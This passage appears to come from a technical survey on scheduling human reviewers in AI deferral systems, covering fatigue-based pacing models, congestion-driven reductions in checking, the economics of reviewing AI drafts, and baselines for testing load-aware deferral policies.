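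When an AI also sorts the queue by urgency, its mistakes affect which posts wait. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) studies a system in which an AI predicts each post's class and each reviewer receives a random share of the posts. The standard rule serves the class whose oldest post has the highest product of review speed and marginal harm from delay. Lee and colleagues correct this harm for the AI's error rates. Suppose each further hour of delay does harm equal to 10 times the hours already waited for hate speech, and equal to the hours already waited for other posts. If 70% of the posts in the "hate speech" queue and 10% of those in the "other" queue really are hate speech, the corrected weights are 7.3 and 1.9. When review times are equal, a post in the "other" queue that has waited four hours (1.9 × 4 = 7.6) then goes ahead of a post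 in the "hate speech" queue that has waited one hour (7.3). Without the correction, their scores would be 4 and 10, so the post in the "hate speech" queue would go first.

Lee and colleagues proved that their rule is close to optimal when reviewers work near full capacity. In a simulation with ten classes of real online comments, it also beat the best of 672 configurations of deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. *When AI Is Not Enough* (2025) derives a comparable priority rule for radiologists who read exams that an AI has already sorted. Its model includes anchoring, the influence of a first opinion. In the model, anchoring makes radiologists spend longer on exams that the AI misclassified and can change which group they should read first.

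The order of review matters less when the queue is short, and the queue's length depends on decisions made long before a case arrives. Lee and colleagues therefore choose the number of reviewers together with the share of posts that an initial AI filter settles, to minimise the total cost of filtering, misclassification, hiring and delay. Near full capacity, they can estimate the delay cost without simulating the whole queue, by simulating a reflected Brownian motion, which is a random path that cannot fall below zero. They found that standard measures of prediction quality track the total cost only when filtering or hiring dominates it.

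An invented example shows why the choices belong together. A platform receives 100 posts an hour and assigns those the AI doesn't settle to reviewers at random. Each reviewer can handle 12 an hour and costs 30. Each post waiting or in review costs 5 per hour, and the AI's mistakes cost 20, 40 or 90 per hour at a coverage of 60%, 70% or 80%. By the M/M/1 formula, the total cost per hour is:

| Reviewers | 60% coverage | 70% coverage | 80% coverage |
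|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | queue grows without limit | 205 | 199 |
| 4 | 240 | 193 | 224 |
| 5 | 220 | 215 | 253 |
| 6 | 238 | 241 | 282 |

The best coverage is 80% with three reviewers, 70% with four or five, and 60% with six. The cheapest combination is 70% coverage with four reviewers, which a team can easily miss if it tunes the filter before hiring.

Reviewers in this example never make mistakes. Suppose instead that errors add a cost of 2 per reviewed post when a reviewer is fully utilized, and proportionally less at lower utilization. The lowest-cost option in the table is then 80% coverage with three reviewers, at 221 per hour. The previous best option costs 231 because its reviewers are busier and handle 50% more posts.

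## Pacing the work of an operator who tires

The admission rules for review queues decide which cases join, but a free reviewer still takes the next case at once. A system can also hold that case back while the reviewer rests, which control engineers call *task release control*. They took the idea from production planning and applied it to people who supervise unmanned aircraft or watch surveillance video. Unlike the simulated experts in FALCON's benchmark, the operators in most of these models recover between cases, so the timing of work matters.

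### A server that slows down with use

Savla and Frazzoli describe the operator by a state x between 0 and 1, the form of recent utilization introduced earlier. It changes according to

dx/dt = (b − x) / τ

where b is 1 while the operator works and 0 at rest, and the time constant τ sets how quickly past work fades. From a starting state x₀, the equation gives

- 1 − (1 − x₀) · e^(−t/τ) after working for a time t
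- x₀ · e^(−r/τ) after resting for a time r.

With τ = 5 minutes and x₀ = 0.5, five minutes of work raise x to 1 − 0.5 · e⁻¹ = 0.82, and five minutes of rest then lower it to 0.82 · e⁻¹ = 0.30. Fifteen minutes of rest would remove 95% of the accumulated tiredness. With this τ, the model therefore describes tiredness that comes and goes within minutes, not a decline over a whole shift.

A designer can compute x from ordinary logs. Jog, La and colleagues (2019), in *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component*, give a version that updates x in discrete steps to α · x + (1 − α) · b. For one-minute steps and τ = 5 minutes, α is e^(−1/5), or about 0.82. They also describe a simpler measure, the share of the last T minutes spent working, in which each minute counts fully until it is T minutes old and then not at all.

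In Savla and Frazzoli's model, x affects only how long a case takes. A case started in state x takes S(x) seconds, where S is a convex function (one that curves upwards). It may be U-shaped, so that operators are slow when underused, quicker at moderate use and slow again when overworked. Savla and Frazzoli, in *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators*, use a curve from one of their earlier experiments:

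S(x) = 229x² − 267x + 99

This gives 99 seconds for a fully rested operator, 21 seconds for one at the best state (x = 0.58), and 61 seconds for one who never stops.

### The best rhythm of work and rest

Suppose the operator starts every case in the same state x. During the case the state rises, and the operator then rests until it has fallen back to x. Savla and Frazzoli call this a *one-task equilibrium*. Adding the working time to the resting time gives the length of one cycle:

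T(x) = τ · ln[ 1 + (e^(S(x)/τ) − 1) / x ]

With the curve above and τ = 300 seconds, the shortest cycle starts at x = 0.655 and lasts 33.5 seconds, with 22.4 seconds of work and 11.1 of rest, so the operator finishes about 107 cases an hour. Without any rest, x approaches 1, each case takes 61 seconds, and the operator finishes 59 an hour.

The operator should therefore get the next case only when x is at or below 0.655. Savla and Frazzoli proved that no other schedule can keep the queue stable at a higher arrival rate. Their proof rearranges the periods of work and rest in any schedule that begins and ends in the same state into one-task cycles. None of these can be shorter than the best cycle, so n cases take at least n times as long as the best cycle. The result requires S(x) to rise steeply enough near x = 1, and if service never slows with use, continuous work is best.

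Pacing matters most after a burst of arrivals. Suppose a case arrives every 40 seconds, or 90 an hour, and the operator's state x has settled at about 0.53. Then ten extra cases arrive at once. An operator who works without rest finishes 15 cases in the first seven minutes, while about ten more arrive. By then x has reached 0.88 and each case takes more than 40 seconds, so the backlog starts to grow again and never stops. Under the release rule, the operator clears the extra cases in about half an hour.

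At this arrival rate, any threshold between about 0.53 and 0.81 keeps the queue stable, so the threshold need not be exact. This helps because nobody knows S(x) precisely.

The maximum rate is also higher when cases vary in length, because x cannot exceed 1 and a case twice as long therefore needs less than twice the rest. Savla and Frazzoli put the maximum between about 112 and 140 cases an hour when lengths are spread evenly between a fifth of the average and nearly twice the average, compared with 107 for equal cases. In this model, dividing a large job into equal pieces is therefore the worst way to split it.

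These proofs assume that cases arrive at regular intervals. *Stabilizing a Queue Subject to Action-Dependent Server Performance* (2019) extends the idea to random arrivals. It gives the server an activity state that determines its chance of finishing a task in each period, and lets the scheduler order rest while tasks wait. In *Queueing Subject To Action-Dependent Server Performance*, Lin, Martins and La (2020) then looked for policies that keep the queue stable and also reduce the share of time the server works. That goal suits a clinic better than maximum throughput, since a clinic rarely wants its radiologists working at the fastest rate they can sustain.

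### How a fixed time per case turns slowness into error

Savla and Frazzoli model a tired operator as slower but just as accurate, and leave changes in accuracy to future work. Whether slowness causes errors depends on who decides when the operator stops looking. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) distinguishes a free-response setting, where operators take as long as they like, from an "interrogation" setting, where they must answer by a deadline. In the interrogation setting, the modelled operator gathers noisy evidence that drifts towards the right answer, and the chance of a correct decision is an S-shaped function of the time allowed.

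Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, use such a function in their examples:

f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − t))

where t is the number of seconds spent on the case. Suppose that tiredness stretches this curve, so that an operator who is 25% slower needs 25% longer to reach any given accuracy. A fresh operator is right 95% of the time after 8 seconds.

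| Operator | Time needed for 95% accuracy | Accuracy with a fixed 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 8 seconds | 95% |
| 25% slower | 10 seconds | 80% |
| 50% slower | 12 seconds | 58% |

Tiredness lengthens the queue when operators set their own pace, but it causes mistakes when the pace is fixed. A deferral system can move a workplace from one arrangement to the other without anyone intending it. For example, a quota of 48 cases in a four-hour session allows an average of five minutes per case, so a reader who slows down has to look less thoroughly or leave cases unread.

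### Dropping cases to give the others enough time

If an operator has 30 seconds for ten cases, spreading the time evenly gives each case 3 seconds and an accuracy of 12% on this curve. The curve starts near zero because it shows the chance of recognising a target that is present, not of guessing between two answers. Srivastava and colleagues proved that the best plan is to choose some number of cases, divide the time equally among them and drop the rest. Here, that means dropping six cases and spending 7.5 seconds on each of the other four.

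In a deferral system, the dropped cases go to the AI. The last column of this table adds an AI that is right on 80% of them:

| Cases for the human | Seconds each | Human accuracy | Correct, others dropped | Correct, others left to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 12% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6 | 73% | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 92% | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 99% | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 15 | almost 100% | 2.0 | 8.4 |

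With the AI available, the best number of cases for the human to take falls from four to three, because each one must now improve on the AI's 80% accuracy.

Srivastava and colleagues also replaced the time limit with a penalty for every second that each case waits. The best time to spend on a case then shrinks as the queue grows, until it reaches a minimum and drops straight to zero, meaning the operator should skip the case. With ten cases waiting and a penalty of 0.02 per case per second, their formula has the operator skip four cases, spend 6.8 seconds on the next and work up to 8.9 seconds on the last. This is a reason for a deferral system to send fewer cases when the queue is long, rather than the same number with less time for each.

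### Working up to a limit, then alternating

Bastopcu and Ulukus (2018), in *Scheduling a Human Channel*, reach the opposite conclusion about dropping. They use the same equation for x but require it to stay between a minimum and a maximum, and they assume that the benefit of time on a case is concave: the first second is worth most, and each further second adds less. An operator has N similar tasks and a fixed total time. They proved that the best plan processes every task and keeps utilization as high as the limit allows. The operator works without rest until x reaches the maximum, then alternates rest and work so that each spell of work ends exactly at the maximum. (A short rest may come just before the maximum if the next task would otherwise overshoot it.)

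For τ = 5 minutes and a maximum of 0.7, a fully rested operator can work for six minutes before the first rest. After that, an operator who works one minute at a time needs about 30 seconds of rest after each minute, while one who works five minutes at a time needs 6 minutes 40 seconds after each stretch. Frequent short breaks therefore allow much more work than occasional long ones, provided that people recover in half a minute, as the equation assumes.

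The two papers reach different conclusions about dropping cases because they assume different accuracy curves. The human should concentrate on a few cases if the first few seconds on each achieve little, and look at every case if they achieve most of what is possible. Under either assumption, a deferral system should usually leave some cases to the AI, because a few seconds of human attention help only if they produce a better answer than the AI's. For example, if the accuracy curve is the concave 1 − e^(−t/5) and the human again has 30 seconds for ten cases, a human without an AI should spend 3 seconds on every case, which gives 4.5 correct decisions on average. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the human should spend 15 seconds on each of two cases and leave the other eight to the AI, which gives 8.3.

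Bastopcu and Ulukus take the maximum utilization as given. A designer has to estimate it from error data, and setting it too low wastes the expert's time, as a poor quota does.

### Careful or quick service

A system can also change how thoroughly the operator works. Gupta and Srivastava (2022), in *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues*, give the example of airport luggage screening. At each step, the system recommends one of four actions based on the queue length and the operator's cognitive state, a single number that tends to rise during work and fall during rest. The actions are to handle the next task carefully ("high fidelity"), handle it at normal fidelity, rest, or skip the task. Careful work earns a larger reward but takes longer and tires the operator faster. Every waiting task adds a penalty per unit of time.

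In the paper's main numerical example, careful work is best when the queue is short and the operator is near the best state. As the queue grows, the best action changes to normal work and eventually to skipping tasks. If the operator is above the best state, rest comes between normal work and skipping. A short rest can shorten the total delay even when many tasks are waiting, because a tired operator handles each one slowly.

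Such a policy is easy to explain if each change happens at a single queue length. Gupta and Srivastava proved that it does under these conditions:

- The queue is almost never empty.
- Skipping takes less time than resting, resting less than normal work, and normal work less than careful work. The same order holds for the averages of the squared times.
- The times are not too variable, in a technical sense.
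- The gaps between the average times are large enough.

The last condition reads

G + t_s · γ^(t_H) / (1 − γ^(t_max)) ≥ D · t_max / (1 − ρ)

where G is the smallest gap between the average times of neighbouring actions, t_s the time needed to skip, t_H the average time for careful work in the present state, and t_max its average in the most tired state. γ is the discount factor per unit of time, D the largest average discount over one action, and ρ an upper bound on that discount across all states. The left side is a minimum for how fast the cost of the slower action grows with each extra waiting task, and the right side is a maximum for the quicker one. If the inequality holds, then once the quicker action is better it stays better for every longer queue.

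This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the usual deferral system does not meet it. If skipping means leaving the case to an AI that answers instantly, t_s is close to zero, so D and ρ are close to 1 and the right side is too large for the inequality to hold. The best policy may still have single thresholds, but the theorem no longer guarantees them. A designer should compute the policy before assuming its shape, because in some of Gupta and Srivastava's examples it is best to skip at a middling queue length, work normally at a longer one, and skip again beyond that.

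### A test on 100 people

In *Optimal Fidelity Selection for Human-Supervised Search*, Gupta and Srivastava (2023) tested a related policy on people recruited online. Participants looked for mines in simulated underwater videos that arrived at random and formed a queue. High fidelity meant slow playback, and normal fidelity was three times as fast. They also pressed a key whenever a light turned red, and the study treated slow reactions as a sign of high workload.

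The first group of 20 supplied data for a model with two hidden states, normal and high workload. When the videos played fast, people in the high-workload state found a clearly smaller share of the mines, but at slow speed the two states hardly differed. This is consistent with high workload causing errors when time is limited. However, the model inferred people's states partly from how many mines they found, which weakens the evidence.

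The other four groups, also of 20 people each, either chose their own speed or followed the computed policy. In two of these groups, the person or the policy could delegate a video to an automatic system, which the researchers assumed to be 30% accurate. The score rewarded detected mines and deducted points for false alarms and waiting videos.

| Available actions | Participants chose | Policy chose |
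|---|---|---|
| Fast or slow playback | 1,317 | 1,666 |
| Fast, slow or delegate | 911 | 1,370 |

The policy raised average scores by 26.5% without delegation and 50.3% with it, and both differences are statistically significant. Participants' choices barely changed with the length of the queue, so much of the gain may have come from managing the queue rather than from tracking workload. Testing a policy based on queue length alone would separate these two effects.

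Under the policy, the group with delegation scored 18% lower than the group without it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about 2% of such experiments. An extra option cannot lower the best achievable score, so the model must have predicted the participants' performance incorrectly. Gupta and Srivastava suggest that it delegated videos because it predicted that people under high workload would do badly, when some of them stayed accurate. A deferral system that relies on an average fatigue curve can make the same mistake and take cases away from experts who are still better than the AI.

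The experiment also contradicts the earlier model's assumption that careful work tires people faster. In the fitted model, slow playback was more likely than fast playback to bring a person out of the high-workload state. "Careful" can mean more effort per case or less time pressure, and the effect on tiredness depends on which is meant.

### Adding pacing to a deferral system

A pacing system can give a case to the AI, give it to the human now, or hold it for the human to decide later. In an invented example, the AI is right on a case with probability 0.80, a tired expert with probability 0.85, and the same expert after a five-minute rest with probability 0.93. If a correct decision is worth 1 and each minute of delay subtracts 0.01, waiting is worth 0.93 − 0.05 = 0.88 and is the best choice. If each minute subtracts 0.03, waiting is worth only 0.78, so the expert should take the case at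 once. This calculation leaves out other cases in the queue, which a rest would also delay, though the expert would read them in a better state.

The release rule also determines how many cases the system can defer. With the U-shaped curve above, an operator can handle 59 cases an hour in the long run when working without pause, and 107 when paced. If 120 cases an hour qualify for review, no pacing rule lets the operator review them all, and the AI has to take at least 13 an hour. The rule with the highest throughput may not give the highest accuracy, so a designer who has measured errors should use those measurements to choose the release threshold.

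### The Yerkes–Dodson law

Most papers on these models cite the Yerkes–Dodson law, according to which people perform best at moderate arousal and worse when drowsy or overstimulated. Savla and Frazzoli call the laws behind their model "widely accepted", but psychologists are less sure of them.

In 1908, Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to tell a bright box from a darker one, using electric shocks. They measured how shock strength affected the speed of learning, with two to four mice per condition, and did not measure arousal or performance in the usual sense, as Nieuwenhuis (2024) explains in *Arousal and performance*. On the easy task, stronger shocks led to faster learning. When the boxes were harder to tell apart, the shock that produced the fastest learning was weaker. A later re-analysis found that even the curve for the difficult task became a straight line under another definition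 of learning speed. The inverted U between arousal and performance comes from Donald Hebb in 1955, and *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* criticises Hebb's version for leaving out the difficulty of the task. Rivera, Smyth and colleagues (2026) reviewed the history of the Yerkes-Dodson law in *From mice to music* and concluded that the lack of empirical support leaves its validity uncertain.

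The best recent evidence favours an inverted U. Nieuwenhuis describes a 2024 experiment by Beerendonk, Mejías and colleagues, in which each participant made about 3,500 decisions about faint sights and sounds while the researchers recorded pupil size as an index of arousal. People were most accurate and quickest at medium pupil size, and the pattern largely remained after the researchers removed the effect of time spent on the task. The University of Amsterdam (2024), where the work was done, describes the earlier evidence as mixed. The tasks were simple, and arousal varied naturally rather than in response to a heavy workload.

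For pacing, the models' weakest assumption is that a busy operator is highly aroused. Someone who has read similar images for two hours may be both busy and drowsy, in which case more arousal would help and rest might not. Task difficulty is also a problem, because a deferral system sends the human mostly hard cases, and an operator state that suits easy cases may not suit hard ones.

Savla and Frazzoli's theorem requires only a convex service-time curve that rises steeply at high utilization, not the law itself, and a designer can check the logs for such a curve. Frazzoli and Savla (2012) call their evidence from human operators preliminary in *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators*. The English breast-screening readers showed the opposite pattern, reading faster as a session went on. If service keeps getting faster with use, under the theory the operator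 should work continuously, and a forced rest would only lengthen the queue. But faster reading may also be less careful, and a designer can't tell that from service times alone.

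## Reviewers who check less when the queue is long

A reviewer can make more mistakes under load without being tired. When other cases are waiting, an extra minute on the current case delays all of them, so a sensible reviewer stops checking sooner and accepts a higher risk of error. This reviewer chooses to speed up, unlike the operators in the pacing models, who slow down the more they work.

### When to stop checking

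Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, modelled a service provider who must identify each customer's type. The provider can run imperfect tests in sequence, each of which improves the diagnosis but delays everyone in the queue. After every test, the provider updates the probability that the customer is of a given type. The best rule is to keep testing while this probability lies inside an interval and to diagnose once it leaves. The interval depends on the congestion and the number of tests so far, and under some additional conditions it narrows as either increases.

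For an invented example, take a moderator who receives posts of which half are harmful. Each check takes a minute and gives the right answer 80% of the time. A wrong decision costs 1, and each waiting post costs 0.01 per minute. If the queue stays the same length while the moderator works on one post, the best rule is to stop as soon as one answer leads the other by a certain number of checks:

| Posts waiting | Lead needed to stop | Average checks per post | Accuracy |
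|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4.8 | 98.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 2.9 | 94.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 40 | 0 (guess at once) | 0 | 50% |

The moderator is equally skilled and rested in every row. Checking less when the queue is long is one reason to expect reviewer accuracy to fall as the number of waiting cases grows, which is the assumption used to extend the admission rules.

Alizamir and colleagues also found that congestion can justify a diagnosis that contradicts the tests. Suppose only 10% of posts are harmful and the first check on a post points to harm. The probability that the post is harmful is then 31%. If no other posts are waiting, the moderator should check again. But if 20 posts have arrived in the meantime, the best choice is to leave the post up, even though the only check pointed to harm.

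The interval also depends on the mix of cases. It is narrower when the types are hard to tell apart at the outset, presumably because the waiting cases will then need more checks as well. All of these effects occur only when there is congestion.

### What people did in the laboratory

Kremer and de Véricourt (2022), in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, tested a model of this kind on people. Participants diagnosed cases while others built up. Gathering more information improved accuracy but took time. The model predicts that people should gather plenty of information when few cases are waiting. As congestion rises, they should sometimes diagnose with little or no information, or stop waiting for a pending test result.

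Participants reacted to congestion too weakly. They stopped gathering information too early when the queue was short and information cost little, and too late when the queue was long. As a result, they were less accurate and had higher congestion costs than the best policy. The keywords of Kremer and de Véricourt's working paper include "task completion bias", which suggests that people were reluctant to abandon a diagnosis they had begun.

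In the moderation example, a moderator who always waits for a lead of two checks does both kinds of harm. With two posts waiting, the moderator reaches 94.1% accuracy, when 98.5% would be worth the delay. With ten waiting, the moderator spends almost three minutes on each post, when one minute would be best. A designer who calculates reviewers' accuracy from the optimal rule will therefore overestimate it in quiet periods and expect it to fall too steeply as the queue grows.

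People did better in a simpler task. In *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021), participants played front-line workers who, after one failed attempt to solve a request, could try again or transfer it to an expert. They transferred more requests when others were waiting and showed no systematic bias in how strongly they reacted. The queue was either empty or not, and participants' choices did not affect later congestion. People may respond quite well to a plain signal that someone is waiting, but make mistakes when they also have to judge how the queue will develop.

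### The price of a reviewer's attention

In *Queue & AI*, Silvia Bartolucci and Pierpaolo Vivo apply the trade-off to people who check drafts written by an AI. After a first glance, the reviewer puts the probability that a draft contains an error at π. If the reviewer then spends r hours on it, the probability that an error survives is

π · e^(−κr)

where κ is the reviewer's skill at finding errors. With κ = 2, half an hour of review removes 63% of the risk, and the next half hour removes 63% of what is left. (A fuller version adds a floor for errors that no amount of review would reveal.)

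Let K be the loss from an escaped error and θ the price of an hour of the reviewer's attention, which reflects the delay to other cases. The reviewer chooses r to minimise

θ · r + K · π · e^(−κr)

The first moment of review reduces the expected loss at a rate of κKπ, so it is worthwhile only if κKπ exceeds θ. The reviewer should therefore pass every draft whose risk is below the threshold

π* = θ / (κK)

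without checking it, and spend

r* = (1/κ) · log(π / π*)

hours on each of the others. Review time rises only with the logarithm of the risk. Putting r* back into the first formula shows that the remaining risk is exactly π* on every draft the reviewer checks, however risky it was at the start. The threshold is thus also the error rate that careful, rational review leaves behind.

The price θ depends on the queue. Write λ for the number of drafts arriving per hour, C for the hours of attention the team can supply per hour, τ for the average human time per draft, and q for the average of that time squared. The average wait is then

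W = λq / (2C · (C − λτ))

This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which extends the M/M/1 result to service times of any distribution. Bartolucci and Vivo set θ equal to the waiting cost that a small increase in τ would create. If each hour of waiting costs c, this gives

θ = c · λ³ · q / (2C · (C − λτ)²)

The price of attention, θ, determines how long reviewers check. Their checking determines τ and q, which in turn determine θ. An equilibrium is a *fixed point* of this loop, a value of θ that reproduces itself.

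In the paper's worked case, 0.75 drafts arrive per hour, and the team can supply one hour of attention per hour. Both κ and K are 2, c is 0.5, and a missed error costs an average of 1.5 hours of later work. Bartolucci and Vivo then make risky drafts more common and change nothing else. The last two rows below apply their formula for r*:

| | Ordinary mix of drafts | Riskier mix |
|---|---|---|
| Price of attention, θ | 0.426 | 1.316 |
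| Risk threshold, π* | 0.106 | 0.329 |
| Human time per draft, with later repairs | 40 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Utilization | 50% | 62% |
| Average wait | 45 minutes | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| Time spent checking a draft with 20% risk | 19 minutes | none |
| Time spent checking a draft with 50% risk | 46 minutes | 13 minutes |

When more drafts are dangerous, reviewers check each kind of draft less, and the error rate remaining in checked drafts triples. These numbers are illustrative, not fitted to any workplace, but a deferral system causes a similar shift by design because it sends people the cases the AI is least sure about. Raising coverage gives reviewers fewer cases but a riskier mix, so it doesn't necessarily give them more time for a case of a given risk.

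### When AI assistance relieves an overloaded team

A missed error often comes back to the same people as a complaint, an appeal or a repair. In the model, the average human time for an AI-drafted task is therefore

τ_A = r + p · R

where p is the probability that an error escapes a review of r hours, and R is the average time needed for the rework.

Suppose a team is overloaded when it does everything by hand, so that λ · τ_H exceeds C, where τ_H is the time per task without AI. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI drafts stabilize the queue only if their share of the tasks is greater than

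(λτ_H − C) / (λ · (τ_H − τ_A))

This requires τ_A < τ_H. It also requires λτ_A < C, because otherwise even a share of 100% is not enough.

Suppose 1.1 tasks arrive per hour, each takes an hour by hand, and the team has one hour of attention per hour. With AI, the team reviews each draft for half an hour, and 15% of drafts need another 2 hours 20 minutes of rework. A task that starts from an AI draft then takes 0.85 hours on average, and the queue is stable if more than 61% of tasks start that way. If 20% of drafts need rework, the average is 0.97 hours, which is still faster than working by hand, but no share of AI drafts can stabilize the queue. If 25% need rework, using AI takes longer on average than doing the task by hand.

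AI assistance can lengthen waits even when the queue is stable, because waits also depend on how much task times vary. In another of the paper's examples, manual tasks take about an hour each with little variation. AI-assisted tasks average 0.85 hours, but a few need long repairs. When 0.5 tasks arrive per hour, the formula for W gives an average wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. The AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour.

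Data from software teams suggest that AI assistance doesn't always reduce people's workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that after projects adopted an AI code reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests (code changes proposed for review) and about 14% more comments per pull request. In a survey described in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume.

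### What a system learns from quiet periods

A deferral system trained on reviews from quiet periods will overestimate how much a reviewer improves accuracy at peak times. Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of being right on a case, and the reviewer starts from the AI's answer. Under the ordinary conditions in the table, the reviewer spends 19 minutes on the case and is right 89% of the time. The rejector learns to defer such cases because the reviewer is more accurate than the AI under those conditions.

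Under the congested conditions, the reviewer approves the same case without checking it. Accuracy is 80%, the same as the AI alone, and the answer arrives after an average wait of 1 hour 46 minutes. On a case where the AI has a 50% chance of being wrong, the system again predicts 89% accuracy but achieves 67%. Deferral still improves accuracy, by 17 points instead of 39.

In this model, review can only remove errors from the AI's answer, so even a rushed reviewer is never less accurate than the AI. A reviewer who works without seeing that answer can do worse than the AI when rushed. The moderator with ten posts waiting is right 80% of the time, so an AI that is right on 85% of those posts should decide them itself.

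Giving the rejector the queue length as an input reduces the overestimate, but the system still needs an admission threshold to account for the delay its deferrals cause.

### How the loop settles or runs away

When a system defers more cases, the queue grows, and each minute spent on one case delays more of the others. Reviewers check less, more errors escape, and some of these return as rework, which lengthens the queue again. But checking less also frees time, so the net effect on the queue depends on whether reviewers save more time than the rework takes.

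The break-even point follows from the paper's equations, although Bartolucci and Vivo do not derive it. Cutting the review of a draft by one minute saves that minute and adds κ · π* · R minutes of rework on average. In the ordinary mix this is 2 × 0.106 × 1.5 = 0.32 minutes, so checking less eases the queue and the loop settles. In the riskier mix it is 0.99 minutes, and checking less saves almost nothing. Once the threshold passes

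1 / (κR)

which is one third here, every further cut adds more work than it saves.

Bartolucci and Vivo note that several equilibria can exist, and they report the least congested one. Solving their equation numerically for the riskier mix gives two more. One is a state in which reviewers check nothing:

| | Reported equilibrium | Nothing checked |
|---|---|---|
| Price of attention, θ | 1.3 | 5.8 |
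| Drafts with an escaped error | 32% | 69% |
| Utilization | 62% | 78% |
| Average wait | 1 hour 46 minutes | 4 hours 38 minutes |

The team and the drafts are the same in both columns. The remaining equilibrium lies between these two, at a price of about 2.2, and acts as a tipping point if reviewers keep adjusting to the congestion they experience. After a small surge, the price falls back to 1.3. If a surge pushes the price above 2.2, reviewers check less and less until they check nothing, and they continue to check nothing even when arrivals return to normal. The better state disappears if arrivals rise by about 1.3%. With the ordinary mix of drafts, the state in which nobody checks anything is not an equilibrium.

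Even the worse state has a finite queue in this example. It runs away only if the team cannot keep up with the rework from unchecked drafts, that is, if

λ · (average risk) · R ≥ C

In the riskier mix, each unchecked draft leads to an average of 62 minutes of rework, so the limit is about 0.97 drafts per hour. A designer can estimate all four quantities from records. If the left side is well below C, the loop may do a lot of damage, but it cannot make the queue grow forever. The calculation assumes that the team repairs every error on the first attempt, and the limit is lower if some repairs fail.

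Reviewers can go past the break-even point because K is a fixed number. When attention becomes more expensive, the hours spent on rework become more expensive too, but K doesn't change. If K covers only the other losses and reviewers value each hour of rework at θ, the threshold becomes

θ / (κ · (K + θR))

This stays below 1/(κR) at any price, so reviewers never cut their checking so far that doing so adds work. One way to encourage this is to return missed errors to the team that passed them and count the repair time in its workload. If the errors go to customers or another department instead, the reviewers' queue looks healthy because somebody else is doing the rework.

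### Evidence from code and patent review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that aimed to double its output with AI. Pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Within months, automated review covered more pull requests than human review, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. This fits the first half of the loop, in which more work leads to less checking. The second half did not appear, since the rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat. The automated reviewers may have caught the errors that people no longer looked for, or the unchecked changes may have been safe.

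Reviewers can also check less for other reasons. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. A growing backlog would explain all three changes.

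But approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, and a hurried reviewer would presumably check code from people and agents alike less closely. Longer delays were also not associated with significantly more approvals. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, meaning that people stop looking closely after many uneventful reviews, combined with a growing workload. They had no direct measure of the code's quality, so they could not rule out that the agents had improved and deserved more trust.

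Research on patent examiners provides better evidence that time itself matters. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. A promotion is unlikely to make someone less skilled, so the shorter time is the more plausible cause.

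### Rest for the tired, a shorter queue for the hurried

Fatigue comes from work already done, while hurry comes from work still waiting, so they need different remedies. Suppose the moderator with five posts waiting takes a ten-minute break while a new post arrives every two minutes. If the moderator was tired, the break improves accuracy. If the moderator was hurried, the break makes things worse, because the queue grows to ten posts and accuracy falls from 94% to 80%, by the earlier table. If a colleague then takes five of the posts, the hurried moderator's accuracy returns to 94% immediately, whereas a tired moderator would still need the break.

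The two problems can also worsen each other. When a tired reviewer slows down, the queue grows, and the longer queue gives the reviewer a reason to check less. A break helps with both only if somebody covers the incoming cases or the system defers fewer of them until the reviewer returns.

Hiring and limiting the inflow both shorten a queue, but limiting the inflow can work for longer when demand keeps growing. Naito considers institutions such as patent offices, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submissions easy to produce. If the total review time needed grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity once postpones overload by only 2.6 years. A limit on what enters review can slow that growth. But Naito accepts that hiring and better tools may keep pace in a hospital that controls its own caseload.

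## Testing a load-aware deferral policy

A designer can test a deferral policy in simulation, then on logged human answers, then alongside the current system without affecting its decisions, and finally in a trial that randomly varies people's workload. Each test takes more effort than the one before. Only the trial measures how accurate people are under the workload that the new policy creates.

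### What the policy has to beat

The AI alone is the minimum baseline, because a policy that overloads its expert can do worse than no deferral. The next baseline is a fixed threshold with a well-chosen workload cap, because beating a poorly chosen cap is weak evidence for a more complex policy. In the shared-load example, where the expert starts at 95% accuracy and loses 3 points for each extra tenth of the cases, a cap at 60% of cases gives a total accuracy of 82.2%. A cap at 41% gives 84.2%, the highest any policy can reach in this example.

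The last baseline is a myopic rule that knows the current load but ignores how deferring one case harms the others. A policy that beats this rule gains something by counting that harm. If it beats only the standard rule, its entire gain may come from measuring the expert's error properly.

Published comparisons rarely include this baseline. Zhang and colleagues came closest in their ablation of FALCON, when they also gave the modified one-stage method a workload estimate, but they report that test only for CIFAR-100. Simple baselines can be strong, as in Mou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, where the version with one head per time step, a myopic rule for external drift, did about as well as the recurrent version.

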